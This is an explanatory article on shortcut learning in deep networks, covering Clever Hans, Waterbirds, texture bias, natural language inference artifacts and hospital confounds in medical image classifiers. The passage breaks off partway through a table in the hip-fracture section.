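# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in deep networks, and how human annotations expose them

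## What is a shortcut?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives right answers on data similar to what a model learned from, but fails when some incidental regularity in that data disappears. For example, a model that sorts photographs of animals may score well on cows by detecting grass, because most photographs of cows show grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. These models are mostly deep neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Nobody writes a network's decision rule in advance, so people have to test the network to find out which rule it has learned, and the usual test can miss a shortcut completely.

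Much of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and returns a label y from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers collect examples that already carry labels and adjust the parameters θ until the classifier's answers match those labels as closely as possible. With n training examples, they minimise the average

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

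where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the answer departs from the label. This is standard training, or empirical risk minimisation in the textbooks. The formula rewards agreement with the labels and is silent on how the classifier should reach them.

To check whether a trained network works on new cases, developers usually split their data at random before training and hold one part back for testing. This is an in-distribution test, because both parts were drawn from the same source in the same way. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as scans from another hospital or animals in unfamiliar surroundings.

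### Clever Hans

The standard illustration of a shortcut is Hans, a horse owned by the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. In the early 1900s, Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled experiments in a tent in von Osten's courtyard, which he described in *Clever Hans* (1907).

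Pfungst alternated questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the result, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst then tested Hans in large blinders and found that he relied on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

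An earlier round with smaller blinders nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Hans kept trying to look around the edges, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual cue. An experiment that only partly removes a cue can therefore make a subject that depends on the cue seem not to need it.

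Hans's public performances resembled in-distribution tests. The questioner always knew the answer and stood in view, so the questioner's head movement always coincided with the right answer. More performances like these could not have shown whether Hans was working out the answer or reacting to the movement. Pfungst found out by separating the movement from the right answer.

### Stars and moons

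In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer correlated with shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by the object's position and made no effective use of its shape.

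At least three rules correctly classify the original pictures of stars and moons. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested classes, each contained in the one before.

- All possible rules. Most are useless. A rule that answers "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel fails even on the training data, because moons contain white pixels too.
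- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these fail on fresh pictures from the same source, because they depend on peculiarities of the particular training examples. This failure is called overfitting, and an in-distribution test detects it.
- Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. The shape, position and pixel-counting rules all belong here.
- The intended rule, which continues to work when position or size changes. For stars and moons, most people would say that this is the rule based on shape.

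A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test without being the intended one. No in-distribution test can separate the two in the star-and-moon case, and the reason is simple. The shape rule and the position rule give the same answer on every picture that the source can produce, so they have the same accuracy on any sample from it, however large. Where two rules f and g disagree now and then, the test can register a difference, but only a limited one:

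|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

The gap in accuracy between two rules cannot exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on one picture in a hundred, a rule that is wrong every time they disagree loses one percentage point of accuracy, which a developer could easily attribute to noise.

Out-of-distribution tests can do better, though each one exposes dependence only on what it varies. Randomising the size of the objects would break the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule. Geirhos and colleagues ask that such a test involve a clear shift from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. People must decide the intended solution, because nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right basis for an answer. The shortcuts available to a network also depend on its design. A convolutional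 network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken the position shortcut, but it could still have counted white pixels.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

Researchers have often used "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably, both for a pattern in the data, such as the stars' position at the top right, and for a network's reliance on that pattern. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates the two terms. It defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is not relevant to the intended task. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A given model may exploit the correlation fully, partly or not at all.

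Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, and a representative sample of photographs will show this. Others come from how people gathered the data, for example when only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. Steinmann and colleagues add that a spurious correlation can be perfect, so its strength doesn't reveal whether it is spurious. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat in the same photographs, the lake would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

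Statistics alone therefore cannot identify a spurious feature. Write Y for the label and A for some feature. The two are correlated, in the broad sense of not being independent, when

P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y),

that is, when knowing A changes the probabilities of the labels. Every spurious correlation meets this condition, but core features, the ones that belong to what the label means, usually meet it too. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates the problem with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" go with a positive label. Yet if the sentence is about a movie instead, the label usually stays positive, whereas "the pizza was greasy" turns it negative.

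Eisenstein formalizes this with a toy grammar in which every review concerns pizza or sushi, half the reviews are positive, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza is associated with positive reviews. The probability that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.8 that is 90%, against 50% for reviews in general, so the condition holds. But α describes the tastes of one group of reviewers. Among people who prefer sushi it could be negative, and a classifier that took the word "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would then be wrong more often than right. The meaning of "amazing" is much less likely to change between groups.

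The condition can also fail for a feature that matters. Suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "wasn't delicious". The word "delicious" by itself then carries no information about the label, but swapping it for "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of any sentence that contains it. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the subject matter.

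Reliance is a property of the model, and measuring it requires an intervention, which means changing one feature while keeping everything else the same and seeing how much the output changes. For a photograph of a bird, that could mean comparing the classifier's output for the same bird on water and on land. Such a minimal change is called a counterfactual edit. Observing outputs without intervening is not enough, because even a classifier that used only the bird would answer "waterbird" more often for pictures with water, since more of those pictures contain waterbirds.

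### A worked example: Waterbirds

Researchers have most often studied this problem with the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

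Each combination of a label and a spurious feature forms a group, so Waterbirds has four. *ExMap* (2024), which tests a later method on the dataset, gives the size of each group in the training set. The last column below shows how a rule that used only the background would perform on each.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
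| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but 85% of those with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background, so the background strongly predicts the label. A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images. The 240 it gets wrong are every image in the two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

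Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. It is 0% for the background rule and would be 100% for a rule that always recognised the bird, though their average accuracies on data like the training set differ by only five points. Sagawa and colleagues split the birds of each kind evenly between land and water in their test set, to have enough examples of the rare combinations. If every test image counted equally, the background rule would score 50%. They instead report an average that weights each group by its share of the training set, which would again give the rule about 95%. Anyone comparing Waterbirds results across papers needs to know which average each paper reports.

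Real networks fall between the two extremes. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to ResNet-50, then a widely used image network, and got an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group. When they stopped after a single pass through the training data, average accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was more than 53 points lower, at 6.7%.

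Low worst-group accuracy is strong evidence of a problem, but it does not directly measure reliance on the background. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that Waterbirds also has unequal numbers of the two labels and of the two backgrounds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a network may miss waterbirds on land partly because it predicts "landbird" too often in general. Moving the same bird from one background to the other would help separate this tendency from reliance on the background. Worst-group accuracy is also available only to someone who already suspects the background and knows which background each picture has.

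### Attribution maps and human evidence

When researchers don't yet suspect a particular shortcut, they often begin with an attribution map, which scores each pixel or word by its estimated contribution to the model's output. In a photo of a bird on a lake, high scores on the lake and low scores on the bird would suggest that the network relied on the background. However, methods for computing the scores differ, and a map can misrepresent what the network used.

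Human evidence is the words, regions or features that people mark as the reason for a label, such as an outline drawn around the bird in a photo. If a model's attribution map highlights different parts of the input from those people marked, researchers have a candidate shortcut to test.

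## Which shortcuts have been found in image and language benchmarks?

Most of the standard cases come from papers published between 2016 and 2019 and concern models that have since been replaced. They still matter because each paper exposed its shortcut with a test that other researchers could reuse. These tests include looking at where the evidence for an answer lies, moving the object somewhere new, making two cues disagree, hiding part of the input, and writing examples in which a suspected cue gives the wrong answer. They support different conclusions, and a model that passes one test may fail another.

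### A photographer's tag on horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used computer vision benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and then on PASCAL.

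The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above the rest. But the Fisher vector classifier scored far lower on cows (47.60), sheep (49.58) and dogs (42.28).

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's output and works back to the pixels. At each step it divides the score R_j of a unit j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

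R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

The pixel scores add up to the output. The deep network's high scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark.

The researchers then edited pictures to check whether the classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

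Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye, so the same paper introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture of a class and shrink the maps to a common size.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which gives a network of links between pictures.
3. Find clusters in that network by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Completely separate clusters each give an eigenvalue of zero. In real data the values are only close to zero, and a sudden jump after the first few suggests how many clusters there are.
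4. Have a person look at the clusters and decide what each has in common.

SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horses. The maps in one cluster centred on a horse and rider, and those in another on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The maps in the other two centred on the tag, one cluster for upright pictures and the other for wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound when people inspected its maps by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

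To measure how widespread such habits were, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around each object in PASCAL. They divided the average positive score of the pixels outside the boxes by the average inside. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mostly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. But a high ratio doesn't always mean a bad rule. The deep network's ratio was also high for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear in the same photographs.

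Clustering maps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut more readily than the other tests in this section. Looking at a few separate maps gives much weaker evidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that no number of individual maps can show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. It demonstrates SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, and the maps separated into one cluster based on colour and another based on the digit's shape. A person still has to recognise what is wrong with a cluster, and maps are better at showing where the evidence is than what it is. If a network recognises an animal by its fur alone, for example, the high scores will fall on the animal, so the map will look correct.

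### Wolves, huskies and snow

Many accounts of shortcuts mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately made this classifier bad by hand-picking 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

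"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment on whether people notice when a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, of which eight were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that greys out patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the changes. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so seeing the pictures a second time may account for part of the change.

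The paper also reports a shortcut that nobody planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94.0% of held-out messages. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the held-out messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

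### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

The often-cited example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. The top label for cows in a pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99, but the top five labels for cows by the sea included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, so the paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Because the camera never moves, nearly every picture from a site has the same background.

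Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites and tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine other sites. The animals were largely the same across sites because all the sites were in one region.

| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
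| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled at new sites. The network may have learned which animals go with which background, as Fergus (2026) describes in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, but other differences between sites could also contribute. The second row shows that cropping away most of the background, using boxes that people had drawn, more than halved the errors everywhere, but the error at new sites was still over twice the error at familiar ones. This remaining gap could come from the background left inside the rectangular crops, or from differences in lighting, camera type and the angle from which animals pass. Testing at a new place measures the loss of accuracy there but does not identify the feature that caused it. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a classifier fails at a new hospital.

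Newer models still have this problem. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to camera-trap pictures from Africa. It was right on 84.77% of African test pictures but only 16.17% of the American pictures from Beery and colleagues. This test is harder than the original because the continent and many of the species change along with the background. Fergus reports much better results for wildlife in the United Kingdom. An openly available classifier, further trained on British animals, correctly labelled 90.6% of 20,212 pictures from a citizen-science project outside its training data. It works on crops from a separate animal detector, which is now a common arrangement. The result shows that current systems can do well on new data, but Fergus does not report accuracy on familiar sites, so it is unclear how much accuracy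 they lose.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Where two cues normally occur together, a researcher can build pictures in which they point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this with shape and texture. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

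shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, the network from the Waterbirds experiments, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks of the time. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

The training data had much to do with this reliance on texture. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, so texture alone is often enough to narrow down the label. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a guide to the label. When they trained ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures, its shape bias rose to 81%.

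Later models came closer to the human score on the same pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very large image network matched people more closely than any earlier model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures in words. These models chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time, and rewording the question could shift one model's preference for shape between 49% and 72%.

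It is less clear whether the score measures a shortcut at all. Texture is at least partly a core feature, since an elephant's skin, unlike a copyright tag, is part of what an elephant looks like. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. They also object to the ratio, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let networks trained on ImageNet choose from all their labels, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so about three quarters matched neither. The texture in these pictures covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised ordinary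 networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did, even though masking doesn't change the network.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network's preference between two conflicting cues need not match how much it relies on either in ordinary pictures. They removed one cue at a time and recorded how much of its original accuracy each network kept. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80%. When they cut the pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. Some of the loss may come from the unnatural edges that shuffling creates, but a network that classified by texture alone should have lost much more accuracy from the smoothing. The conflict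 test is good evidence that older networks weighed texture more heavily than people do when texture and shape disagreed, but it does not show that they ignored shape.

Building conflicts between cues is still a productive method, and not only for studying texture. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven other kinds of conflict and tested them on current open models that take both pictures and text. Preferences mostly varied from model to model. When the name of one object was written across a picture of another, Gemma-4-12B chose the pictured object in 93.4% of cases and InternVL3.5-8B in 56.7%. People chose it in 67.5%, between the two models, whereas their preference for shape was at the extreme.

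### Answering without the first sentence

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outside" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The dogs are chasing a rabbit" might be true, so the label is neutral. "Nobody is in the field, and the dogs are asleep" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction. Because the label depends on both sentences, a person who sees only the hypothesis can do little better than guess.

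In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled about 67% of examples in SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions, and 53% in MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Always choosing the most common label would score about a third. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the same approach on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label score on several.

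The cues in SNLI came from the way people wrote the data. Its creators showed crowdworkers a caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers who write many such sentences fall into habits. Denying something is a quick way to write a false sentence, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. For true sentences, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption did not mention. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) trace many such cues to assumptions in the task design and to vague instructions for annotators.

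If a classifier predicts the label well from the hypothesis alone, the hypotheses must contain a spurious correlation with the label, but a classifier that reads both sentences may not use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether two language models, BERT (2018) and its successor RoBERTa (2019), used such correlations after training on MultiNLI. One AI model rewrote sentences to remove a suspected cue, such as the word "never", without changing the relation between premise and hypothesis, and another checked that the relation was intact. If the trained classifier's confidence in the label associated with the cue fell, they concluded that it relied on the cue. Of ten cues, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not respond to the contradiction cues that affected BERT, even though both were trained on the same data. In a separate experiment on the sentiment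 of reviews, the procedure found no cue that the model relied on.

A low score on partial input does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because some cues appear only when the two sentences are presented together. The same reasoning applies to questions about pictures, which researchers test by withholding the picture.

### Sentences written to defeat a rule

Word overlap is a cue that depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the words of the premise usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers had learned this as a rule, so they wrote a test set on which the rule fails half the time. The test set, named HANS after the horse Clever Hans, covers three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before.

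| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: it entails any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

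HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. BERT classified about 84% of MultiNLI's test examples correctly. On HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was nearly perfect on the pairs where the hypothesis follows and far worse than chance on the rest. A classifier that merely found the sentences confusing would have made mistakes in both halves.

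The training data contributed a good deal to the failure because it contained very few pairs that break the rule. When McCoy and colleagues added pairs like those in HANS to the training data, the models improved greatly. Ravuru and Srivastava later raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points by retraining on examples selected so that the cues they had confirmed no longer predicted the label. But a good score on HANS rules out only these three rules, and only for the simple sentences its templates produce. Building such a test also requires someone to guess the shortcut first.

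*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed that BERT could get most of its score on an existing test of argument comprehension from cues in the answer choices. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use Google. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task, but it still reached up to 71% when it saw only the two assumptions. The strongest cue was the word "not", which appeared more often in the right assumption than in the wrong one.

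Niven and Kao removed the cue by adding a mirrored version of every question, in which they negated the claim and swapped the right and wrong assumptions. For example, "Google is not a harmful monopoly" became "Google is a harmful monopoly." Each pair of assumptions then occurs twice with opposite answers, so any rule that looks only at the assumptions picks the same one both times and gets 50% accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell to chance. A rule that matched a "not" in the claim to a "not" in the assumption could still have worked on the mirrored questions, but BERT had evidently not learned such a rule either. Other researchers have since had people write similar small changes for many datasets, called contrast sets.

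## Which shortcuts have medical image classifiers taken?

Hospital practices create many spurious correlations in medical images. Sicker patients go to particular wards, wards have their own scanners, and treatment can leave a tube or an ink mark in the image. A network may learn to recognise any of these instead of the disease. Radiologists can help catch such shortcuts by identifying which parts of an image bear on the diagnosis. The date, department and machine that many hospitals record for each scan can also help.

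Most of the studies below report the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with the disease than to a randomly chosen picture without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a rule that only answers yes or no, the AUC is a simple average:

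AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Sensitivity is the share of pictures with the disease that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of pictures without it that the rule does not flag.

### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third collection, from Indiana, for external testing. The three collections contained 158,323 X-rays. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases in which the radiologist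 mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on pictures from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from those hospitals, but 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. The higher figure is misleading even for the two hospitals, because the network scored 0.733 on NIH pictures alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai pictures alone, about the same as networks trained on a single hospital. Most of its advantage came from comparisons between a picture from one hospital and a picture from the other.

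A rule that flags every chest X-ray from Mount Sinai as pneumonia, whatever the image shows, does very well on this data. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH, which gives the rule an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

The network could have applied this rule, since a network that the researchers trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of pictures from NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right were an especially strong cue, but cropping them out would not have removed all signs of the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH pictures, most of the 49 regions into which the network divided each picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

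Training at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

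To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new pictures from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
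| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the internal test. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the internal and external scores were almost the same. The rise in internal scores is solid evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the label. The size of the drop in external scores is much less certain, because the Indiana collection contained only 39 images with pneumonia.

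### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector to see what it had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 older NIH images as negatives. Their second dataset seemed less prone to such differences because its positives and negatives both came from Spain's Valencia region, although from different periods and partly different hospitals.

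Networks trained on either dataset had an internal AUC above 0.99. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.76, a loss of roughly half the advantage over guessing. Simpler models lost as much. Collecting all of a dataset's images in one region had not solved the problem. The two datasets might also have defined a case differently, because people choose images for publication that show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. To test this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, but the gap between internal and external AUC remained.

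A failed external test does not identify the cause, as the camera-trap results showed, so DeGrave and colleagues looked for it in the images with three methods. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left-right markers, arrows, image edges and diaphragm. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors usually classified the redrawn images differently, but this doesn't show which changes mattered, because the networks made several at once.

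Editing one feature at a time gave the most direct evidence. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image, the detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. The estimate for the positive image fell only slightly and stayed near 99%. Almost none of 1,000 control swaps, which used random patches of the same size, had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the estimate, but it stayed below 1%.

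Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in both datasets. If either feature correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can use it and still pass the external test. They inferred from several experiments together that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease, though none of the experiments measured that share directly.

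In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases to future datasets. This breaks the perfect link between hospital and label, but the experiment by Zech and colleagues suggests that the proportion of positive cases should also be similar across hospitals.

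### Hip fractures and matched patients

Researchers can test for many shortcuts at once, without editing any images, if a hospital has kept good records. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech et al., 2019) did this with 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which were labeled as fractures. The data included five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Image models predicted all 19 better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.78 for fractures. A model that used only the process variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image model.

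The researchers then built test sets in which these variables no longer predicted a fracture. They matched each of 207 pictures with a fracture to the most similar picture without one, using more of the recorded variables to judge similarity in each successive set.

| How they chose the pictures without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
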